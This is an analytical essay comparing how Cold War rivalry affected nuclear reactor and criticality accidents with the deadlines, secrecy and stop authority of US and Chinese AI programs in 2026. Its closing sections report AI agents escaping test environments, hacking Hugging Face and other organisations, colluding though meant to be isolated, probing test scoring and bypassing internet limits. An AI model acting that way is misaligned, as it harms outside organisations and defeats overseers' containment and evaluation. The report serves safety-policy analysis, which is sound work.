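Britain had built the reactors in a hurry. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear secrets with its wartime partner in 1946, and British ministers wanted a bomb of their own. The first reactor started up in 1950, and Britain tested a bomb two years later. By 1957 the government wanted a hydrogen bomb and expected that an international agreement might soon stop nuclear tests. The reactors therefore had to make tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in such weapons, as well as plutonium. Part of the urgency came from the government's hope that a British hydrogen bomb would persuade its American ally to cooperate again.

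The reactors used graphite to slow neutrons. Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, which stores energy that can escape later as a burst of heat, so operators had to heat the graphite from time to time to release the energy gradually. They began this procedure on 7 October and heated the core a second time when the temperature seemed to be falling too soon. Their thermometers were placed for normal running rather than for this procedure, so part of the core was hotter than they knew, and it caught fire. They discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day.

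Sir William Penney led the inquiry. His committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee blamed the second heating and found that the operators had lacked suitable instruments and detailed written instructions. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1957), a member asked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, for an independent inquiry. Macmillan replied that the Atomic Energy Authority had appointed Penney's committee with his approval. The Authority ran the reactor, and Penney was in charge of its work on nuclear weapons. Like the investigators at Baikonur, he was well qualified to find the technical fault but had little reason to ask whether the government had demanded too much. Macmillan withheld the full report, partly to protect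 the talks with the Americans, and it was not released until 1988.

Haste is only part of the explanation. Air-cooled reactors were quicker to build than water-cooled ones, but the designers also thought they were safer, because a water-cooled reactor might run out of control if it lost its water. The designers knew little about stored energy in graphite when construction began, and the demand for bomb material kept the reactors running while they were still learning about it. This fits the view that the technology was too new to be well understood at least as well as it fits the view that people chose to accept a known danger.

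Filters at the top of the chimneys limited the damage. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran a separate research laboratory, had insisted on them, though some colleagues ridiculed the precaution. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* reports that critics called the filters Cockcroft's Follies and an expensive delay, and that they trapped roughly 90 percent of the escaping radioactive material. If that figure is right, the release would have been about ten times larger without them. Cockcroft was not responsible for plutonium output, and he had enough standing to delay a rushed program for a safety device.

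After the fire, the authorities destroyed contaminated milk but evacuated nobody, and according to Countryfile many residents were unaware of the release. In 1959 Parliament passed a law that placed commercial reactors under state inspectors, but it exempted the Authority's own sites.

### The Soviet submarine K-19

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The shipyard laid it down in October 1958, and it entered service in November 1960, according to a table that accompanies Alimov's article. InsideHook's *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster* reports the view of the historian Taylor Downing that the construction was too hasty because the Soviet Union was trying to catch up with the United States. (The title is wrong, since several Soviet nuclear submarines came before it.)

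On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, a pipe began to leak in the cooling system of one of the Soviet submarine K-19's two reactors. The reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel after the water had boiled away. According to an account released by the US Department of Defense, nobody could reach the pipe because of an engineering oversight. The crew welded together a makeshift cooling system from the drinking water supply and pipes from elsewhere on the submarine, including the weapons systems. Teams of three worked in the reactor room for five to ten minutes at a time, wearing gas masks and raincoats. Eight men died of radiation sickness.

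The most important question is why the crew had to improvise. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, a study for the Nordic countries, cites sources claiming that the builders left out an emergency cooling system because it would have delayed the submarine and because the navy wanted experience with the new type. If this is true, it is a very clear example of postponed safety work. But Ølgaard also cites a claim that the system was installed and failed, and no document or named official settles the matter. He expects that early Soviet naval reactors had weak emergency cooling because early Soviet power stations did. Those power stations were not built to catch up with American submarines.

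The leak itself may have had a more ordinary cause. During tests before K-19 entered service, the pressure gauges failed and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres in a system designed for 200. The captain in charge reportedly did not tell his superiors, so nobody repaired the damage. He may have kept quiet to avoid delaying the submarine or to protect himself, but the sources do not give his reason.

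Rivalry made the emergency worse. Alimov writes that the crew could not call for or accept American help, although they were close to NATO facilities. But the habit of refusing help outlasted the Cold War. When the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, the Kremlin rejected foreign help for a week, and all 118 people on board died.

The Soviet navy was also slow to learn. In February 1965, workers refuelling the submarine K-11 at a shipyard in Severodvinsk lifted a reactor lid too high. This pulled out the control rods attached to the lid and started an uncontrolled chain reaction. Nobody had marked the height limit correctly, and no neutron detectors were running. In August 1985, a similar refuelling accident on K-431 near Vladivostok killed ten people. By then the navy could no longer reasonably blame the novelty of the work, as it could have in 1965.

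### American naval reactors under Rickover

The United States Navy was in the same race. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor program from 1949 to 1982, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for either to overrule him. He interviewed the officers who would run his reactors and kept representatives at the shipyards who reported directly to him.

In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, while it was still at the dock. Inspectors found that the builders had used the wrong kind of pipe. Nobody could be sure where else they had installed it, so Rickover ordered them to replace all the suspect piping. *Nautilus* did not sail until January 1955, still more than three years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine, so the delay did the Navy little harm.

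A better test came after Sputnik, when American officials thought they were falling behind. The Navy brought forward its first submarine with Polaris ballistic missiles from 1963 to 1960. To save time, builders cut an unfinished attack submarine in two and inserted a missile section. The submarine, *George Washington*, left on its first patrol in November 1960, the month K-19 entered service. Both countries had hurried to put missiles on a nuclear submarine, but only the Soviet one had a serious reactor accident. The American engineers had the advantage of using a reactor type that was already running in another submarine.

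Ølgaard counted 35 accidents on Soviet and Russian ships in 7,700 reactor-years up to 1994, and six on American, British and French ships in 4,100. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so the rates were 4.5 and 1.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years. For severe accidents, they were 2.6 and 0.7. All 16 accidents that involved the reactors were Soviet. If the risk per reactor-year had been the same on both sides, the chance of all 16 happening on Soviet ships would be about 1 in 900.

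Ølgaard warns that the United States Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. He checked the Soviet accidents against reactors the Soviet navy dumped at sea or laid up with damaged fuel, and most matched. He had no comparable check on the American record. He also left out a small leak in the reactor circuit of an American submarine, which the crew repaired at sea. Counting it would raise the chance of so large a difference between the navies arising by luck from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 140. The difference is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

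Two other American accidents show the limits of Rickover's authority. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho, outside his program, killed three men when one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. In April 1963, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The probable cause was a failure in the seawater pipes, which the case study *Submarine Down* (2006) attributes to bad brazing, a way of joining metal pipes. Rickover controlled the reactor but not this piping. His standards may have contributed to the loss, because the reactor probably shut down during the flooding and the crew could not restart it quickly under the cautious rules then in force.

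After *Thresher*, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a program that requires inspectors to certify the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out. The Navy has lost one submarine since, *Scorpion*, whose shortened overhaul had left out the certification work. The Cold War continued for another quarter of a century, so the improvement did not depend on the race easing.

The United States had one advantage in this comparison, because it was ahead for most of the period and a country that is ahead can take the time to stop and replace pipes. Britain and France were behind and had no reactor accidents at sea in Ølgaard's count, but they had only 500 reactor-years between them. Even the Soviet accident rate would have produced only about one accident in that time.

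### Accidents without a military rival

The Soviet icebreaker *Lenin* was a civilian ship that kept Arctic sea routes open. In 1966 one of its three reactors lost its cooling, and some of the fuel was so deformed that workers could not unload it. They dumped all three reactors off Novaya Zemlya the next year. *Lenin* was the first nuclear icebreaker, so the novelty of the technology could explain the accident as well as Soviet institutions could, and neither explanation requires an arms race.

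Chernobyl is a stronger case because Soviet engineers had decades of experience by then. On 26 April 1986, the station's fourth reactor exploded during a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps in a blackout. By several accounts, the director had signed off the unit as complete at the end of 1983, in time for the annual plan, although the test had failed or was still outstanding. In 1986 the staff had to run the test during a planned shutdown or wait for the next one. They disabled safety systems and ran the reactor in an unstable condition. Its control rods could briefly increase the power as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another station in 1983, but Chernobyl's operators did not understand the danger. About 30 people died within a few months.

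That end-of-year signature closely resembles the holiday deadline at Baikonur, and the operators' ignorance resembles that of the villagers and doctors earlier in Soviet nuclear history. The plant was meant to generate electricity, but the arms race still had some influence, because the design descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs and came from the same secretive ministry as they did.

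The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, happened during civilian work rather than in a weapons program. On 30 September 1999, three workers at a company called JCO were preparing uranium for an experimental reactor. To save time, they poured the solution from buckets into a wide tank not meant for it, putting in about 16 kilograms of uranium when the limit was 2.4. This started a chain reaction that lasted about 20 hours. Two of the men died. The company had been simplifying the procedure without permission for years, while it was trying to cut costs. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues suggest in *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (2000) that easier-to-use equipment might have prevented the accident.

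The end of a race can be dangerous too. Ølgaard repeats a Western media report that a power company near Murmansk cut off electricity to a naval base because the navy had not paid its bill. A submarine at the dock needed the power to cool its reactor, and soldiers forced the company's staff at gunpoint to restore it.

| Program | Military rival | Deadline | Stop authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
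| Windscale, 1957 | Yes, and behind | Hydrogen bomb before a possible test ban | None independent of the Authority | Fire and contaminated milk |
| K-19, 1961 | Yes, and behind | Reported haste, but no dated order | None on record | Eight dead |
| American naval reactors, from 1949 | Yes, mostly ahead | Polaris moved from 1963 to 1960 | Rickover | No severe reactor accident on record |
| *Thresher*, 1963 | Yes, mostly ahead | None known for the dive | Rickover for the reactor, nobody comparable for the sea-water pipes | 129 dead |
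| *Lenin*, 1966 | No | None known | None on record | Destroyed reactor |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No | Annual plan, then a planned shutdown | Weak state inspectors | About 30 dead within months, widespread fallout |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | No | Workers wanted to finish quickly | Regulator, unaware of the changed method | Two dead |

The table includes only well-known cases, so counting its rows would repeat the mistake described at the start. It is still useful for ruling out simple claims, because accidents happened with and without a rival, and the reactor program with the most powerful safety authority has the best record even though it was in a race.

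### Criticality accidents from 1953 to 1999

McLaughlin and colleagues, a team of American and Russian specialists, compiled a more complete count of criticality accidents, in which enough plutonium or enriched uranium comes together to start an unplanned chain reaction. Their review describes 22 such accidents in plants that processed these materials. It leaves out power reactors and treats research experiments separately. It gives exact dates and covers both sides of the Cold War.

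| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958–1965 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Around 1960, each superpower had roughly one accident a year. McLaughlin and colleagues put the later rate at about one every ten years. They note that most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when high production seemed vital. This pattern is consistent with rivalry raising the risk, but it could also reflect the plants doing far more work, since production grew greatly in the same years.

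We would need the number of accidents per ton of material or per thousand operations to tell whether each operation became more dangerous or the plants just did more work. The review describes the growth of production only in words when it discusses the accident rate, so its counts cannot be properly adjusted for the amount of work. The rise before 1960 may therefore not be evidence that operations became more dangerous. The lack of accidents in the first period isn't evidence of care either, because the plants were handling much less material then.

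The later drop of nine-tenths in accidents is more informative, because a smaller workload alone could explain it only if the plants had cut their work by about as much. The United States cut its production of bomb material sharply from 1964, which may explain part of the American decline. But the Soviet Union kept making weapons plutonium on a large scale into the 1980s, and its plants had eight accidents in the eight years to 1965 and only two in the next 22. The risk per ton almost certainly fell, though we cannot calculate by how much without output figures.

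The shape of the vessels is a likely reason for the accidents. In a long, thin vessel, many neutrons escape before they can split another atom, so a chain reaction is unlikely to start. In a wide one, safety depends on people limiting how much fissile material it holds. McLaughlin and colleagues report that before the country's first accident in 1953, nearly all Soviet process vessels had the dangerous shape, in order to maximise production. By 1968, the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. By this account, the plants had postponed safety work for the sake of output. They were able to replace the vessels during the Cold War, which suggests that production had depended on the dangerous vessels less than managers had believed.

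The 1953 accident at Mayak, in which Karatygin lost his legs, shows how much safety with the wide vessels depended on the people using them. Managers had added a second row of vessels because the first could not hold all the plutonium solution the plant was producing. Each vessel had a limit of 500 grams of plutonium, but the two workers were combining 624 grams, even without the unrecorded five litres. One physicist looked after criticality safety part time, the operators had no training in it, and the building had no alarm.

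Elsewhere haste had less to do with weapons. In October 1965, a plant at Electrostal, near Moscow, planned to add a third filter to keep uranium oxide out of a vacuum system, but production restarted before workers could install it. Within two weeks a chain reaction began in the system, because one of the existing filters was missing and the other was loose. The uranium was enriched to only 6.5 percent, far too little for a bomb, so the plant was probably making reactor fuel. The accident at Mayak that December happened partly because an operator misheard a number over the telephone. A laboratory gave him the result for batch 1826 instead of batch 1726, and he loaded more than seven times the permitted amount of uranium.

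Simple measures greatly reduced the number of accidents, which suggests that they were avoidable. Managers bought safer vessels, hired specialists and adopted written standards. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) gives similar reasons for the decline, adds better oversight, and dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last anywhere to 1999. Some of McLaughlin and colleagues' findings do seem to fit Perrow's theory that such accidents are unavoidable. They found that no accident had a single cause and that none was due to equipment failure alone. Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved liquids or slurries, which can end up in unexpected places, and none happened in storage or transport.

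Incentives changed as well. Work at Mayak resumed within several days of the December 1965 accident. But since the mid-1970s, according to the American Nuclear Society, an accident has tended to close a plant for a very long time, and sometimes for good. Even managers who care only about output now have a reason to avoid accidents, which raises *H*, the harm as they value it, in the inequality used earlier.

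Authority to stop work did not always prevent accidents. In December 1968, after a chain reaction at Mayak had injured a worker, a radiation supervisor forbade the shift supervisor to enter the room. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving, went in and received a fatal dose. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one fatal accident to a supervisor's wish to put things right before management found out. In such a workplace, fear of blame can lead people to break safety rules.

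### What the comparison permits

Without the Cold War, the United States would not have tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, and the Soviet Union would probably not have built the plants at Mayak and Sverdlovsk when it did. In that sense the race caused all four accidents, but it also caused everything else in the programs, including the precautions. This does not show that people doing the same work without a rival would have been more careful.

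Accidents can happen without rivalry, and so can recklessness like that at Baikonur. At Chernobyl, managers had a plan to meet and a test they had put off, and at Tokaimura a company cut corners to save money. Rivalry also does not always lead to accidents. Fear of Soviet missiles led directly to the deadline for sending the Polaris submarines to sea, but their reactors did not fail. A clean record can be partly due to luck, as the close calls Sagan describes show, but luck alone is unlikely to explain decades of difference between the American and Soviet navies' safety records.

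The comparison is consistent with rivalry being one of several sources of pressure. Rivalry raised the demand for output and shortened the time for learning. Soviet managers had wide plutonium vessels because they wanted more plutonium to compete with the United States. No comparison here measures the size of the effect. The early years of the race were also the early years of the technology, and the state furthest behind also had the weakest regulators. The higher accident rate on Soviet ships could come from any of these factors.

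Chernobyl makes it more plausible that the waste tank explosion and the Sverdlovsk leak could have happened without an arms race. Both accidents required only a badly run plant, and the Soviet Union had badly run plants in civilian industry too.

The evidence that safety authority can offset the pressure is better, although it comes from only a few cases. Rickover, Cockcroft and the SUBSAFE inspectors all made people in a hurry wait. Cockcroft and the inspectors were not responsible for meeting the production target. Rickover did have to deliver reactors on time, but he was also responsible for their safety and was hard to overrule. These officials could protect only what they had authority over. Rickover could have a pipe torn out of *Nautilus*, but he had no power over the sea-water joints on *Thresher*. A state that is ahead can also grant such authority more easily. The United States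 could lose a few months in 1954 and still be years ahead, while Soviet officials in 1949 believed they had no months to spare. No program in the comparison had an official with Rickover's power to enforce safety in a state far behind its rival, so we do not know whether such an official would have kept his position.

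## State-run AI programs and the pressures on them in 2026

Governments directed and paid for the Cold War weapons programs, but in 2026 private companies develop the most capable AI models in the United States and decide when to release them. Companies also lead in China. A few AI programs are state-run, but the American ones mostly use companies' models in laboratories and the armed forces.

### Which programs governments run

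| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| State-run | Genesis Mission, Department of War projects | Military AI programs, government research institutes |
| State-funded, with outside teams doing the work | Projects outside government that hold Genesis awards | Companies with money from state investment funds |
| Private | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

The American government has no known project to build AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed one in November 2024, with multiyear contracts for AI companies and priority access to scarce supplies, but the proposal remains a recommendation.

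Among state-run AI programs, the Genesis Mission comes closest to an arms race in its rhetoric. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for dominance in AI and an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The task it sets is narrower. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, is to build a computing platform where scientists can train specialised models and use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes an early project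 in which the laboratory connected a Google system to its Frontier supercomputer to speed up scientific software.

The money is also modest for a second Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models. Some of the agencies' share may not be new spending. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senators proposed a ceiling of roughly $468 million for Genesis-related work.

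Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in a memo of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. One develops AI agents for planning and fighting battles, another turns intelligence into new weapons faster, and a third offers commercial models to the department's three million staff. The department directs and pays for these projects, but Hegseth expected to rely on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into AI.

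Two initiatives from the autumn of 2026 sound like state programs but are not. The White House accord of 29 September is a one-page voluntary agreement on how companies should control their own models. The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that it is not a research laboratory. Its name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", and does not mean that the government has built a superintelligent system.

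In China the boundary between state and company is harder to draw. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 that set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) warned against reading such plans as proof of a single centrally managed effort, because ministries, local governments, companies and universities pursue their own interests. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a private hedge fund. The state supports the industry through research grants, local subsidies and investment funds, including a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan set up in January 2025.

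China also has public institutes that work directly on advanced AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government backing, has AGI as its stated aim. This does not show that it leads Chinese research or that the government has set it a deadline. The armed forces also run AI programs, but much less is known about them.

### Deadlines and the rival

The Genesis order sets deadlines counted from the day Trump signed it. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify computing resources, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review the laboratories' capacity for experiments run by AI. Within 270 days, or by 21 August 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform worked for at least one challenge, if Congress had provided the money.

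The order does not link these dates to what China might achieve by then, and it states no penalty for missing them. It presents rivalry as the reason for the program, much as competition with the United States was the reason for the R-16, but the schedule looks like ordinary administrative planning. A year later Gil described the mission as a "decade-long endeavor", which does not sound like a project that must beat a rival to a single goal.

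The January memo puts much more weight on speed. Hegseth wrote of a race several times, and once of an "AI arms race", though he referred to "adversaries" without naming China. He gave each of the seven projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration. Project leaders report every month, and the department's AI office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. If a project leader stopped to investigate a problem, the project would presumably fall in that ranking.

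One of Hegseth's deadlines was for the armed forces to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. The 30 days start when a company such as OpenAI or Google releases a model, regardless of what foreign armies are doing. Competition between American companies can therefore set the pace of a government program.

Senior government officials describe delay as dangerous. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express. His only published deadline is for a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within 120 days, which would be around the beginning of February 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement.

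China's published targets resemble Genesis more than the Pentagon memo. The 2017 plan presents AI as a field of international competition and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its milestones fall at the ends of China's five-year planning periods. In August 2025 the State Council added targets for AI use across the economy, calling for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A ministry could rush to meet these targets, but they measure how widely people use AI, not whether China overtakes the United States. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese military has deadlines based on American progress.

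### What the programs keep secret

Much of Genesis is public. The Department of Energy announces its awards, and the order requires an annual report to the president on publications, prototypes and partnerships. The order also requires compliance with classification and export-control rules, and strict vetting of everyone who uses the platform. These are normal precautions at laboratories that also design nuclear weapons. The report's required topics do not include accidents, failed tests or risks, so the secretary could comply fully without mentioning any.

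The Department of War published its general instructions but put its "special initiatives" in a classified annex and ordered faster work on them too. Outsiders cannot tell what these projects are, what deadlines they have or who checks their safety, though the secrecy does not prove that anyone is hiding a danger.

Researchers have only fragmentary evidence about the Chinese military's use of AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from public procurement records of 2020 and found that the armed forces were buying AI for intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and other uses. But the most sensitive purchases would not appear in public records, and a contract rarely shows how carefully the buyer tested the product. The study is also old for a field that changes so fast. China's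 civilian institutes are more open, and several publish papers and release models, but these reveal little about how the institutes handle accidents.

The two governments have taken a small step towards sharing warnings. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a summary of a report by India Narrative. Official talks had resumed only in May, after a break that began in 2024. The channel may help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it does not oblige either government to tell people at risk, such as the operators of a hospital network that an AI agent has entered.

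### Safety review

In his memo, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to work on the basis that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. If Hegseth meant the word in that sense, he put in writing that the department should accept less reliable systems because waiting would be worse, which fits the definition of race-driven risk acceptance.

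The memo does not define "alignment", which in a bureaucracy can also mean agreement among offices. Hegseth may have meant that project leaders should not wait for everyone to sign off. The rest of the memo's paragraph is about learning speed, adoption rates and how quickly projects deploy their systems, so it does not make clear which he meant. Either way, the sentence is a general instruction and does not show that an official fielded a particular system despite knowing of a particular fault in it.

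Hegseth also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, confirms this power and the 30-day rule for new models. In the memo, Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers", including "test and evaluation and certification", and to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

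This wording is ambiguous too, since Hegseth may have wanted to remove the tests or only whatever makes them slow. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his speech about the policy, which does not settle the question. In it, he listed testing among the areas whose barriers the department now treated as "operational risks". The department could speed up testing without making it less thorough by hiring more testers or automating the work, but the board could also drop a test. It is unclear what the board has waived since January, so the evidence so far shows a power to shorten safety review but no documented case of its use.

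The government has also asked for less time to examine new models than officials first considered. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A shorter period leaves less time to find faults, but the change alone does not show whether officials feared losing to China, gave in to companies or thought 30 days was enough.

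If a developer gives the government access to a model 30 days before release, and the Department of War deploys it 30 days after release, the government has about 60 days between first seeing the model and using it. Under the earlier drafts, it would have had 120 days.

Genesis is different because Trump's order neither waives existing rules nor requires a safety review of the AI systems. It asks for cybersecurity measures and for technical standards in laboratories where AI directs experiments. Individual laboratories apply their own checks. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told MeriTalk that his team judged AI-written code partly by whether it was correct. The laboratory requires rigorous testing and expert review before anyone uses such code in scientific software. This is good practice at one laboratory, and it has not prevented large gains, since Hernandez said that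 some tasks that might have taken months now took days.

China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, put much emphasis on political content as well as on privacy and accuracy. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they would usually not cover a military program or an institute's internal experiment. The 2017 plan also calls for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety, which suggests that officials recognised the need for one. There is little public evidence of how such reviews work inside state programs, or whether anyone has shortened one.

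### Who could stop the work

Hegseth's memo lets people who want to go faster appeal to higher officials when others object. An office that refuses to share data must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overrule it or take the dispute to the deputy secretary. The memo gives no one a comparable power to halt a project that seems unsafe.

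Older institutions still provide some protection. American law requires independent operational testing of major weapons before full production, and the board cannot waive that requirement. The office that oversees this testing reports to both Congress and the secretary. But Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025, and much of the software in the AI projects does not count as a major weapon. Commanders can also refuse to use a tool they distrust, though they are part of the organisation demanding speed.

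In Genesis, the energy secretary sets priorities, the president's science adviser provides general leadership, and both are responsible for the mission's success. Congress can withhold money, as it did when it refused the $1.2 billion, but that affects the next year's budget and cannot stop an experiment that is already going wrong. Laboratory managers presumably can stop one under the safety rules that already govern their sites, but the order gives no one similar authority over a model or an AI agent on the shared platform.

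The Super Intelligence Force does not look like an independent check either. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America continues to lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult outsiders, including consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names four members, including Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth had told the holder of that office to set up the board that waives requirements. Michael therefore helps advise the president on the dangers of AI while overseeing the removal of obstacles to it.

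A task force that the Justice Department announced in November plans to coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI, including foreign agents and criminals, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force could help prosecute someone who steals a model, but it does not test models or supervise state programs.

The White House accord comes closer to describing independent oversight, though only for companies. Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and other firms attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of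 independent board members responsible for seeing that problems are fixed.

None of these four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, gives anyone the power to halt training or prevent a release. A board committee could claim that power as part of its duty to see problems fixed, but it might choose a slower remedy instead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

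In China the Communist Party can stop almost any program or company, but the leaders who could halt a project also set its goals, so they are not an independent check on it. Safety depends on whether an engineer or inspector inside a state institute can stop work against a director's wishes, and public documents do not show whether they can.

### Private companies in 2026

The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 happened at private companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have been trying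 mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed a fourth case in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four Anthropic incidents alongside disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

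Outsiders did not always learn of these actions quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic published its first three cases on 30 July, though the tests went back to April. For part of that time, nobody at Anthropic may have noticed the cases, so the delay does not necessarily show concealment.

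OpenAI then slowed down several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use external tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

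Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI lost time as a result, while its competitors were still releasing models.

These events are evidence about competition because they happened while the companies were competing for customers, investors and technical leadership. The companies had agents practise dangerous skills before they could reliably contain the agents, and competition is a plausible reason for the hurry. But nobody has produced a document showing that a manager skipped a precaution to stay ahead of a competitor, and a badly configured test could be ordinary negligence. The pauses, however, show that a company can stop despite competitive pressure, at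 least for a few weeks and after an embarrassing failure.

Some executives doubt that this is enough. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development and for governments to cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which delays its work less than slowing development while others continue. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. NPR reports that Trump largely dismissed the industry's warnings.

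These cases all involve companies, so they don't show how a state-run program would behave. Company managers designed the tests and decided when to pause and what to publish. No minister had set their launch dates, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to shelve its model. Hugging Face could announce the attack because it was a separate company with no duty to keep a government secret. A classified program would have different superiors, different disclosure rules and perhaps no customers to lose.

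The companies' choices still affect state programs that buy their models. The Department of War's 30-day deadline begins with a model's public release, so it never started for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld. OpenAI's decision thus delayed a government program that has no comparable stop authority of its own.

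## From the accidents to AI: the argument and its weak points

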